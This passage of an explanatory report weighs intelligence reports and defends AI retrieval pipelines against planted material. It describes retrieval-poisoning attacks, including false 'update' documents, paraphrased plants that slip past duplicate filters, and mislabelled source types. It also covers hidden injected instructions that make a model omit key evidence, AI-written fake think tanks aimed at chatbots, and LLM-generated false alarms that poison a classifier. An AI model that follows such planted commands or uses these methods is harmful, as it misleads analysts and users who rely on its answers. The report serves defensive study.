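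*PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to defeat systems that compare the fetched passages with one another, or with what the model learned in training, and discount the ones that conflict. The planted document avoids conflict by posing as an update. For a question about Apple's chief executive, it reports that the executive has stepped down and names a successor, whereas a crude attack would simply name somebody else. Every older article then remains true as a record of its time.

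The team tested this with five models, three sets of 100 questions and three conflict-checking methods. The update had the highest success rate in 35 of the 45 combinations, and on average it beat the strongest earlier attack by 9.7 percentage points. Success varied greatly by model. Against one method, on one set of questions, the update succeeded 71 percent of the time with Llama 3.3, 61 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 percent with GPT-5.2. These rates include responses that presented both the true and the false answer as plausible. Attributing the update to named authorities added only one to eight points, so prestigious citations explain little of its success.

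False material is particularly hard to spot in intelligence work when it is presented as an update, because most reports are updates. In the port case, an adversary could respond to Thursday's satellite picture with an article saying that the crew had driven the launchers into a warehouse on Wednesday night. That article would agree with the three websites, the newspaper and the empty quay. A grader using the STANAG criteria would find nothing on file that contradicts the article and would give it at least a 3.

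Other attackers try to evade filters that drop retrieved passages as probable plants when they resemble one another too closely. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) spread one false claim over passages in different styles, each with its own kind of support, and added one passage casting doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They planted five texts per question among 5.2 million Wikipedia passages and tested three models. Against two such filters, their attack succeeded 29 and 26 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the older PoisonedRAG attack.

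Without a filter, both attacks succeeded about 90 percent of the time, so the variety helped only when a filter was checking for copies. Averaged over undefended systems and eight defences, the new attack succeeded 67 percent of the time and the old one 53 percent. The new attack's advantage shrank to about 6 points on a second set of questions. Replacing one supporting passage with the one that expressed doubt raised the success rate by about 7 points.

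Varied wording is weak evidence that sources are independent, because a language model can write the same story three ways in seconds. Analysts tend to take differences in style as a sign of different authors, which was reasonable when such rewriting took some effort. In the port case, a model could also add a fourth article claiming that the satellite company often misdates its pictures.

All these experiments place the planted texts directly in the database and target a question that the attacker already knows. An adversary on the open web must first get the collection software to pick up the article, then guess what someone will ask. The question is fairly easy to guess when a headquarters is planning flights along a coast, since it is bound to ask about air defences. The test questions also concern general knowledge, on which Wikipedia has many true passages. There are far fewer about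 a breaking event at a port, so the published success rates could be too low for that case as easily as too high.

### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives the analyst's question and the fetched passages as one stream of text, so it may carry out a sentence in a passage that reads like an order. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, distinguishes it from planted evidence because the text acts as a command that can turn the model away from the user's question. A web page can hide such text from human visitors, for example by making it the same colour as the background.

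The simple form of this attack is less effective than false evidence at forcing one particular wrong answer. Chen and colleagues included it for comparison, and on undefended systems planted instructions produced the attacker's answer on 41 to 59 percent of questions, while PoisonedRAG's false evidence did so on about 90 percent. But an instruction could also tell the system to leave out the satellite picture or describe the reports as confirmed. The analyst would then get an answer that cites real documents accurately but omits the one that matters.

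NATO's grades are not a reliable way to catch a page with hidden instructions. Every sentence a person can see may be accurate, so a careful grader could properly give the page a good number for credibility. A poor letter for source reliability might warn analysts, but only if someone had already noticed that the site was hostile.

### Campaigns on the open web

The best-known suspected attempt to reach AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that the network was targeting search engines and language models.

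NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways, for 450 answers in all. About a third of the answers repeated the falsehood, and 56 contained links to the network's articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the Pravda network's sites, usually noting that the claims were unverified or disputed. They blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns the Pravda articles.

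The two results conflict less than they seem to, because NewsGuard's figure describes hard cases rather than ordinary use. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had pushed, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted help spreading them. Neither audit can show that the articles changed any model through training, since a chatbot that searches the web could have fetched them while answering. The data-void explanation probably fits better, and it agrees with the laboratory finding that planted texts have the most effect when correct ones are scarce.

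A shortage of other sources is still a problem for an intelligence staff, because new events usually have little coverage. On Tuesday, the only pages about the battery are the three that the adversary may have written. If chatbots repeat a claim because nobody else has covered the subject, collecting other evidence, such as Thursday's satellite picture, will do more good than cleaning up the training data.

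More recent campaigns have imitated research organisations. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy presented itself as an American think tank. According to Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created it, and it published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, none with a named author. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, describes the essays as AI-written and aimed at chatbots. This output does not establish that any chatbot changed its answers.

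*The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, describes a similar operation with links to Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. The institute's posts reached few people, but human readership is a poor measure of success if the posts were meant for search tools.

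Both institutes should get an F because they have no track record, but a busy grader who sees footnotes and familiar names may well give them a C.

### A test on a threat-intelligence pipeline

The experiment closest to an attack on a working intelligence system comes from computer security. Cyber threat intelligence is information about hackers, their tools and the software flaws they exploit, and security teams collect much of it from social media, blogs and forums. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) based their model of a typical pipeline on published systems. Software collects posts, a classifier keeps those that concern security, analysts check the results on a dashboard, and the confirmed items go back into the classifier's training data. This resembles the open-source half of a fusion system, with a classifier in place of the search.

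The team first tested false alarms. It had GPT-4o turn 11,074 real security tweets into texts that looked like security warnings but contained nothing about security, and three professionals discarded 1,340 unconvincing ones. A specialised classifier accepted 97 percent of the rest as security news. GPT-4o, which had written the fakes, accepted 75 percent, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68 percent. The team had refined its instructions to the text generator until enough fakes got past a classifier. Before that refinement, the rates were 87 percent for the specialised classifier and 51 percent for both GPT models, so a careless attacker would succeed less often, but still more than half the time.

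False alarms are meant to use up analysts' time and hide real warnings, so they don't need to persuade anyone for long. An adversary with a real battery to protect at the port might prefer many false alarms to a single lie. Forty reports of launchers at other harbours could draw away the next satellite pass, and staff who had checked the first 30 might not check the true report about the port.

Shafee and colleagues also tested false claims, which they made by altering real reports. The classifier accepted 88 percent of 110,740 paraphrases of genuine warnings. It also accepted 82 percent of another 23,547 warnings in which details such as the product, the organisation or the type of attack had been swapped. The classifier only decides whether a text concerns security, and a warning about the wrong product does, so these are not really its mistakes. The fault is that the pipeline doesn't check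 whether a warning is true before it reaches the analyst. The team recommends adding a check early on. A fusion system that selects reports by how well they match a question has the same gap.

Finally, they added the accepted false alarms, 9,402 texts in all, to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of real items a classifier finds with the share of its selections that are right, and equals 1 when it makes no errors. The score was 0.93 after the first 500 fakes and still 0.90 after 4,500, then fell to 0.57 by the end. The number of genuine security texts the classifier missed rose from 734 to 5,537.

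This took far more material than the 250 documents in the gibberish study. By the last round, nearly half of the texts labelled as security news were fakes, and a team that retrains on confirmed alerts might notice the change sooner. The experiment also assumes analysts would confirm all 9,402. The three professionals knew the texts were fake and judged only whether they looked like security content. An analyst with a live alert would normally look up the software flaw it describes.

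## Combining graded reports into one probability

A fusion rule takes weighted reports, whether honest or planted, and returns a degree of belief in what they claim. NATO's codes don't include one. Ulicny and colleagues call the question of how to combine grades open, and suggest that a B2 report and an independent B4 report of the same claim should perhaps combine into a B3. That is a sensible guess, but software that merges thousands of reports needs an answer for every combination, and people usually look for one in probability theory.

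### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each report then changes the odds by one multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds are converted back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

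Suppose that, before reading any reports, the staff put the probability that the air-defence battery arrived at the quay on Monday night at 10 percent. Suppose also that a local news site has a 0.6 chance of running the story if the battery came and a 0.2 chance if it did not, since rumours are common in ports. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The first article raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, a probability of 25 percent. The second raises them to 9/9, or 50 percent, and the third to 27/9, or 75 percent.

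This multiplication is correct only if the sites are independent. If the second and third sites copy whatever the first one publishes, they would have run the story whether or not it was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 25 percent. A site that checks before copying falls in between. Suppose the regional newspaper phones the harbour office before repeating a story, and so repeats it 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent when it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability from 25 percent to 33 percent, much less than a report from someone who went to look would.

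People often leave out the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false. In *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, Pope, Jøsang and McAnally repeat an example about analysts who detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that it is probably enriching uranium. Krypton fits an enrichment programme, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks. An oil-producing country may well have the gas whether or not it is enriching uranium, and the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. An analyst who asks only how well the evidence fits the favoured explanation will miss this.

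Using odds also removes one fault of the NATO number, its dependence on which reports arrive first. Suppose Thursday's satellite picture had a 0.5 chance of showing an empty quay if the battery came, because the battery could have left by then, and a 0.9 chance if it never came. The picture multiplies the odds by 5/9. After three independent articles, it lowers the probability from 75 to 63 percent, and after three copies, from 25 to 16 percent. Reading the picture before the articles gives the same results.

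### When all the reports may be planted

Independent reports and copies of one report are both cases in which the staff knows how the articles came about. Usually it does not. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an adversary planted every article, in which case they would all appear whether or not the battery came. In the other 95 percent of cases the sites are independent, as before. For three articles the calculation is:

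- If the battery came, the chance of seeing all three is 0.95 × 0.6³ + 0.05 = 0.255.
- If it did not come, the chance is 0.95 × 0.2³ + 0.05 = 0.058.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.255 / 0.058, or about 4.4, where independence gave 27.
- The odds become 4.4 × 1/9 = 0.49, which is 33 percent.

With ten articles, the two chances are 0.0557 and 0.0500. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.11, which raises the probability from the 10 percent the staff started with to 11 percent.

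| Articles, all in agreement | Certainly independent | Certainly copies | 5 percent chance that all are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 25% | 11% |

The probability that the battery came falls because honest sites rarely agree this completely. Even if it came, the chance that ten independent sites would all run the story is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, while an adversary who controls all ten can make them agree every time. Each further article is therefore weak evidence for the battery and stronger evidence of planting. The chance that the articles are planted rises from 5 percent to 65 percent after three of them and 99 percent after ten. Planted articles are no evidence either way about the battery, so the probability that it came falls back toward its starting value.

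Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show the same effect in police line-ups. They estimate from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They then assume that a few line-ups are biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are still weaker evidence than three. The researchers see some sense in an ancient Jewish rule under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict.

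This calculation depends on the staff knowing how many sites could have run the story. Ten out of ten is suspicious, but ten out of 17 is about what an honest local press would produce if the battery had come. A site that doesn't run the story is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. If a collection system stores only the articles that match a search, it discards the sites that didn't run the story, and the staff can't tell ten out of ten from ten out of 17.

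The other assumption is that the chance of planting stays at 5 percent as the number of articles grows. That seems about right for new websites, since anyone who can open three can open ten. It would be wrong for ten long-established outlets with their own reporters, because one actor is much less likely to control all of them. Their agreement should count for nearly as much as it does in the independent column.

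The calculation also assumes that planting is equally likely whether or not the battery is there, but a country may be keener to advertise a battery that isn't. If the chance of planting is 5 percent when the battery is absent and 1 percent when it is present, ten articles reduce the probability that it is present to about 3 percent, well below the starting point.

A report from outside the adversary's reach raises the probability again. Suppose the probability is 33 percent after three articles, and then a source the adversary could not have arranged reports the battery with the same likelihood ratio of 3. The probability rises to 60 percent, whereas seven more websites would have lowered it from 33 percent to 11 percent.

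### Discounting a doubtful source

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio for every report, and nobody has one for an unfamiliar source. Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Jøsang explains in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* that subjective logic, which builds on this theory, replaces a single probability with an "opinion". An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u).

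Discounting is the step that brings in the source. If r is the source's reliability, from 0 to 1, then:

- belief b becomes r·b,
- disbelief d becomes r·d,
- uncertainty becomes everything left over, 1 − r·b − r·d.

Suppose the newspaper's story, taken at face value, deserves 0.7 belief and 0.3 uncertainty. If the newspaper's reliability is 0.8, belief falls to 0.56 and uncertainty rises to 0.44. The same story from a new website with a reliability of 0.2 gets 0.14 belief and 0.86 uncertainty. Subjective logic turns each pair into one probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the claim's starting probability, here 10 percent, and adding the result to the belief. This gives about 60 percent for the newspaper's story and 23 percent for the website's. A report with a reliability of zero leaves the probability at 10 percent.

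Discounting handles each report well, but it does not account for how many reports there are. Dempster's rule, the theory's usual way to combine reports, multiplies their uncertainties when none points against the claim. Three websites, each discounted to a belief of 0.14, together give 0.36, and ten give 0.78. An adversary can make up for poor reliability by opening more sites. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) credit the discounting idea to Shafer and state that the opinions must be independent and that none may be counted twice.

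Other rules avoid this problem but can also ignore honest corroboration. Icard reviews some methods from possibility theory, an alternative to probability, in which the combined score never exceeds the lowest input score. If the rule simply takes the lowest score, ten honest witnesses count no more than one, just as ten copies do. *Subjective logic operators in trust assessment*, by Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, sets out properties that discounting and combining ought to have and proposes new operators that satisfy them. The combined score therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on the scores given to the sources.

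The 2026 paper *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* proposes a way to discount copies directly, for robots that combine several views of the people they work with. The method divides the weight of a source that agrees with connected sources by one plus the total strength of those connections. If the three websites have connections of strength 1 to one another, each counts for a third, and together they count as one report. Without a test condition in which the researchers had constructed a false consensus, plain multiplication did about as well as methods that allow for shared origins, with error scores of 0.052 and 0.053 respectively. The correction therefore helps mainly when someone is faking agreement. It also requires knowing the connections, which an adversary will try to hide.

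### Unknown sources and known liars

An F source is one whose reliability nobody can judge. If a staff assumes that such a source is right half the time and enters "50 percent" for the battery on its word, it raises the probability of the claim from 10 percent to 50 percent without any evidence.

It takes a long record to establish that a source is right half the time. Jøsang and Ismail convert a record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty by dividing the number of true reports, the number of false reports and the constant 2, respectively, by the total number of reports plus 2. A source with 50 true and 50 false reports gets 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty. A source with no record gets no belief, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 1. Both have an estimated reliability of 0.5, but one more true report raises the first source's estimate to only 0.505 and the second's to 0.67.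 An F grade should stand for a wide range of possible reliabilities, so it is sensible to give the report little weight and look for the source's record.

The usefulness of a source that is right half the time also depends on the question. On a yes-or-no question, it is useless if it is equally likely to err either way. If it names one quay out of 50, it is very informative, because guessing would be right only 2 percent of the time.

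A known liar's report can be evidence against the claim. Noise has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it appears equally often whether the claim is true or false. A source that reports a battery more often when there is none than when there is one has a ratio below 1. If it runs the story 20 percent of the time when the battery came and 60 percent of the time when it did not, the ratio is 1/3, and its article lowers the probability from 10 percent to under 4 percent. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) cites work showing that even very bad sources can improve an estimate if the method gives them negative weight, and that only a source that guesses at random is useless.

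Standard discounting loses this information. Subjective logic turns both distrust of a source and ignorance about it into uncertainty about the claim, so neither a proven liar nor a complete stranger has any effect. That is arguably the safer default. Negative weight works only while the liar lies consistently, and an adversary who realises that a staff believes the opposite of what its website reports can publish the truth there. Besides, knowing that one story is false reveals little about where the battery is, because it could be at any of the other quays or at none.

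### Learning reliability from agreement

The reliability r still has to come from somewhere. Truth-discovery algorithms estimate it from the reports themselves, by assuming that good sources tend to agree with one another on the truth while bad ones err in different directions. The difficulty is circular, as Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, point out: to know which sources are accurate one must know which claims are true, and the other way round. Their algorithm goes round the circle until the answer settles:

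1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. Compute how probable each claim is from the accuracy of the sources that make it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Return to step 2 and stop when the accuracies no longer change.

In step 2, a source with accuracy A multiplies the weight of its answer by n × A / (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. In the paper's example, three sources name three different employers for the same researcher, so a simple vote is a tie. Their accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, and there are five possible wrong answers, which gives multipliers of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. The most accurate source's answer gets a probability of about 0.92. Even the source with accuracy 0.4 adds support for its answer, because its errors are expected to be spread over five possibilities. That expectation fails for coordinated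 sources, which all repeat the same wrong answer.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) applies a related idea to sensor networks that may be under attack. The system estimates trust first and then uses it to merge the data. It keeps a full range of possible trust values for each sensor platform, so it can distinguish a new platform from a mediocre one.

Most truth-discovery methods begin by giving every source equal weight, so the result can depend on the majority. The 2015 survey warns that this fails when most sources are bad, and cites an information-extraction task in which 62 percent of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) extends the warning to deliberate attacks. Its sources are paid online workers, and the algorithms give more weight to those who rarely differ from the majority.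 An attacker adds workers who submit carefully chosen values.

At the port, an adversary with three websites could outvote a dock worker who posts that no battery came. The algorithm would then raise the websites' accuracy and lower the dock worker's, so the websites would have even more weight in the next dispute. The satellite company is better protected, since one disagreement hardly affects a record of thousands of pictures.

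### Detecting copies through shared errors

Copy-detection algorithms look for identical mistakes, as teachers do when they suspect cheating. Two sources that don't copy will often give the same true answer, because there is only one, but they will seldom give the same false answer if there are many ways to be wrong.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) shows why shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, using an example of ten sources that list the capitals of five American states. Two poor sources, each right 20 percent of the time, name the same wrong city for New Jersey. If there are 50 possible wrong answers and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries, this error is about 49 times more likely if one source copies the other than if they are independent. The two sources share four answers, three of them false, and the probability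 that they are independent is 0.00004. Two excellent sources also share four answers, all true, and their probability of independence is 0.79, close to the starting value of 0.8.

The benefit appears when the algorithm repeats its loop. Three sources give Albany as the capital of New York, three give New York City and three give Buffalo. After the first round, the algorithm assigns New York City a probability of 0.84 and Albany 0.07. It then discounts the sources that share errors elsewhere in the list, and by the fifth round Albany has 0.94. Dong and colleagues warn that copy detection has to run from the first round. Otherwise a much-copied source can win the early votes, the algorithm will treat its errors as true, and the copying becomes hard to detect.

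Dong's team tested its methods on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often listed different authors for the same book. They checked the methods' answers for 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Books with the right authors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple voting | 71 |
| Learned accuracy, assuming independence | 79 |
| Copy detection, assuming equal accuracy | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
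| Both, with credit for similar spellings | 89 |

Detecting copying helped more than learning each shop's accuracy, which suggests that a staff with limited time should trace the origins of reports before refining its letter grades. Voting among only the ten most-copied shops got 58 percent right, so popularity was a poor guide. The best method slightly overestimated the shops' average accuracy, at 0.61 compared with the 0.54 measured from the book covers. However, none of these shops was trying to defeat the algorithm, and they shared enough books for patterns to emerge.

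Three websites less than a month old have no such history. Suppose, with the settings from Li's example, that two sites are each right half the time and both report a story that has a 25 percent chance of being true. If there are 50 possible false versions of the story, the probability that one site copied the other rises from 20 percent to about 61 percent. If the only alternative is that no battery came, it rises only to 31 percent. Specific shared details, such as the same wrong quay number or the same invented count of trucks, are therefore stronger evidence of copying. An adversary who knows this will vary those details from site to site.

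The adversary can also hide copying by filling its sites with accurate material from weather services and news agencies, since shared truths are weak evidence of copying. The 2015 survey notes that detection through common mistakes fails when sources copy from a good source. The newspaper at the port is the reverse case, because its only shared error may be the battery story, and the staff is still trying to determine whether that story is false.

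Links between sources can supplement the comparison of errors. The survey describes a system for Twitter that used followers and reposts to estimate who had repeated whom. Ulicny's team proposes counting two accounts as confirming each other only if they are at least as far apart in the network as an average pair and no third account with the same report is closer to both. This would catch ordinary reposting but miss coordinated sources whose operator has avoided linking them.

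### Buying a good record

Jøsang and Ismail estimate the chance that a source's next report will be true as

(true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

A new website's reliability estimate starts at 1/2. After 30 true posts about ferry times and road closures, it is 31/32, or 0.97. If the site then publishes the battery story and the staff finds out that it lied, the estimate becomes 31/33, or 0.94. The lie lowers the estimate by only 0.03, and the estimate was still 0.97 while the headquarters was planning its flights.

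The formula assumes that each source has a probability of success that stays fixed over time, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) spell out. A source that builds a good record so that a single lie will be believed violates this assumption. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through earlier honest sales.

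Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested whether such tactics are profitable by simulating an online market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random and a third followed a plan. When buyers relied on the formula above, random cheats made 63 percent of an honest seller's profit, while sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones made 126 percent. Under a rival scheme that ties trust to the value of each sale, these sellers made only 35 percent.

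The port's reports can also be weighted by importance. If each ferry post counts for a tenth of a report, 30 of them add up to 3, and the site's estimate is 4/5, or 0.80, when the battery story appears. If that story counts for 30 full reports and is false, the estimate falls to about 0.11. Older posts can also be given less weight. If each report loses 10 percent of its weight whenever a new one arrives, a lie after 30 true posts lowers the estimate to 0.83 instead of 0.94. The survey of truth discovery also describes methods that give a website a separate reliability for each subject, much as Samet suggested for human graders.

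Fading and weighting mostly punish a source after someone has caught it, and by then the source may be gone. In Kerr and Cohen's market, sellers who opened an account, cheated and moved to a new one made 229 percent of honest profit under the simple formula. They made 292 percent under the value-based scheme because it gave newcomers some starting credit. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) explains that new identities help cheaters because systems often rank an unknown party above one with a bad record. A staff that uses the formula does this too, since a site with one true report and three false ones scores 0.33 and its replacement starts at 0.5.

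*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It simulates chip suppliers that behave well for 500,000 transactions and then turn bad. After enough bad transactions, their reputation ends up roughly where it would have been had they always been bad, and the paper concludes that the tactic offers no long-term advantage. That matters for a supplier that wants to keep selling, but an adversary trying to hide or invent one battery needs only a short-term advantage.

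### Where the numbers come from

The battery probabilities all depend on inputs that somebody chose. If the likelihood ratio per article is 2 instead of 3, three independent articles give a probability of 47 percent, and if it is 5, they give 93 percent. With the ratio back at 3, three articles give 58 percent if the chance of planting is 1 percent, and 17 percent if it is 20 percent. Somebody also has to choose the number assigned to each NATO grade, and people interpret the grades so differently that asking officers for their impressions will not settle which number to use.

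Those impressions also include an unstated starting probability. Samet's captains gave a B1 report an average probability of 0.92. If they had even odds in mind before the report, 0.92 implies a likelihood ratio of 11.5, which would raise a claim that started at 10 percent only to 56 percent. A fusion system that copied 0.92 into its database for every B1 report would therefore overstate the probability of unlikely claims. The system should instead treat the grade as a likelihood ratio and base the starting probability on what the staff knows about the port.

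An agency could estimate the ratios from outcomes by logging, for each code, how often reports with that code appeared when an event happened and how often they appeared when it did not. If F3 websites had reported 60 of 100 real arrivals and had also reported arrivals on 20 of 100 occasions when nothing arrived, the ratio would be 3. Staff could collect such data by photographing a set of harbours on randomly chosen days and then looking up what local sites had said. The days should be random because staff who check only exciting stories never learn how often sites stay quiet when something happens.

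Computer scientists do something similar when they have labelled data. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (2025) sets each source's overall reliability from the gap between its past probabilities and the right answers, then combines that with how much of its belief the source commits in the current case. The 2015 survey reports that even a small set of known truths improves truth discovery. Designers of language-model systems have also begun to weight retrieved documents by source, and they too need known answers to set the weights.

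The chance that an adversary planted the reports is harder to measure. Records from ordinary days show how often honest sites err, but an adversary may keep its sites truthful until the week it needs them, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the chance is low. Past campaigns give a rough guide, biased because we know only about the ones that somebody caught. Until a better method exists, the staff can run the calculation at 1, 5 and 20 percent and give the commander all three results.

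## Source weights and agreement checks in AI retrieval

Designers can limit the effect of planted material after a fusion system has fetched its passages and before the language model reads them. The model does not reliably resist such material on its own. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models exam questions with short reference articles, some accurate and some deliberately corrupted. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, answered 42.3 percent of the questions correctly without articles, 98.6 percent with accurate articles, and 27 percent with articles that contained factual errors. A model's score without articles did not predict how well it resisted false ones, so choosing a more knowledgeable model is not a dependable fix.

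Designers mostly either give more weight to passages from better sources or compare the passages with one another and keep what most of them agree on.

### Weighting documents by source

The simplest source weighting changes the search score:

score = similarity × source weight

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this rule on 120 documents about health. Ten of them were false documents written to resemble the test questions. The researchers chose a weight for each type of source by judgment:

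| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

For each of ten questions, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the best five. The share of results that matched the question's topic rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that were planted documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 results to 14. The weights reduced the number of planted results on four questions, left it unchanged on four and increased it on two.

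That result is weak given how favourable the test was. The false documents were honestly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, so they had some of the lowest weights. The small collection may explain the result. A planted post with a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 0.40 scores 0.32, slightly more than a government page that barely touches on the question and has a similarity of 0.35. Low weights push a planted document out of the top five only if enough good documents exist on the same subject, which is seldom the case for a breaking event.

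The weights were less effective at suppressing planted documents with falsely high source labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an adversary who knows the scheme could label its material as a good source and avoid the penalty. Mislabelling is easiest if software assigns the source type from a site's own description. Such software could have given the Hanover Institute's AI-written essays a weight of 0.70, as an organisation's reports, instead of 0.30.

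An optional refinement in the same paper could also help an adversary. It raises a document's weight according to the weights of its three nearest neighbours in the collection. If an AI-generated article copied most of its text from three government pages and had a similarity of 0.8 to each, its weight would rise from 0.30 to about 0.52. The refinement usually did no harm in the tests, but nobody had written the false documents to exploit it.

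The port example shows what fixed weights can and can't do. The similarities below are invented. The satellite company gets the highest weight because the scheme has no entry for it.

| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three websites | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Newspaper story | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Caption of the satellite picture | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The caption ranks last on similarity alone. Weighting moves it up to second, which could determine whether the model receives it at all. But the newspaper's copied story now ranks first, because a weight for established news doesn't reflect where the paper got this story. The scheme also ranks unknown sources below blogs, much as Samet's captains treated an F as a bad grade. This would penalize a dock worker with a new account as heavily as the adversary's new websites.

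### Weights learned by cross-checking

A system can instead learn each source's weight from how often other sources agree with it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, RA-RAG. RA-RAG searches each source separately and has the model answer checking questions from that source's documents alone. It then discards answers that the documents don't support, groups the remaining answers by meaning, and runs the truth-discovery loop on them. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the answers that win the vote.

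A source's weight is the number of sources times its reliability, minus one. With nine sources, one that matches the winners 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches 10 percent of the time gets −0.1, so it has almost no influence. Searching each source separately gives a website with a hundred articles about the battery only one vote, but an adversary can get three votes by running three websites.

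One test of RA-RAG used nine simulated sources, with honest ones right 90 percent of the time and hostile ones 10 percent. Simple majority voting broke down once more than four were hostile, while RA-RAG held up well. That is better than one would expect, because RA-RAG's loop starts with equal votes, so five sources telling the same lie should win. It probably recovered because the simulated sources often had nothing on a question or gave different wrong answers, both of which coordinated sources would avoid.

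The team then estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against the top 20 results from Google News.

| Source | Claims | Share actually true | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First politician | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Second politician | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| Breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

These estimates are good enough to separate a poor source from a fair one. The system correctly judged about 95 and 93 percent of the politicians' claims but only 80 percent of the news account's posts, because little else had appeared about such recent events. An intelligence staff would have the same difficulty with obscure ports, and probably a worse one.

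RA-RAG also takes fairly little computation to run. With 1,000 sources, it reached 76.8 percent accuracy by consulting only the four most reliable sources that had something relevant. Consulting all the sources raised accuracy to 78.0 percent but took more than 100 times as much text. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance gave 68.9 percent, since a highly graded source is little help if it has nothing on the question.

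Hwang and colleagues warn that their weights stay fixed between updates, so a good source could keep its high weight while spreading falsehoods after someone hacks its account. A website could likewise publish accurate ferry times for a year, then use the weight it had earned to spread falsehoods. Tran and colleagues list traceback methods as a separate stage of defence. These methods can attribute a wrong answer to the documents behind it. The staff could use them to decide which source's weight to cut, but only after somebody had noticed that the answer was wrong.

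### The language model as judge of sources

Language models learn assessments of well-known sources during training, so a designer could rely on those instead of setting source weights. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found such assessments of eight news outlets in models that process both images and text. They correlated with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, but with some clear errors. The paper's threat model describes how someone could exploit the effect to make false content seem credible by attaching a trusted outlet's identity to it, or to make a model disregard true content.

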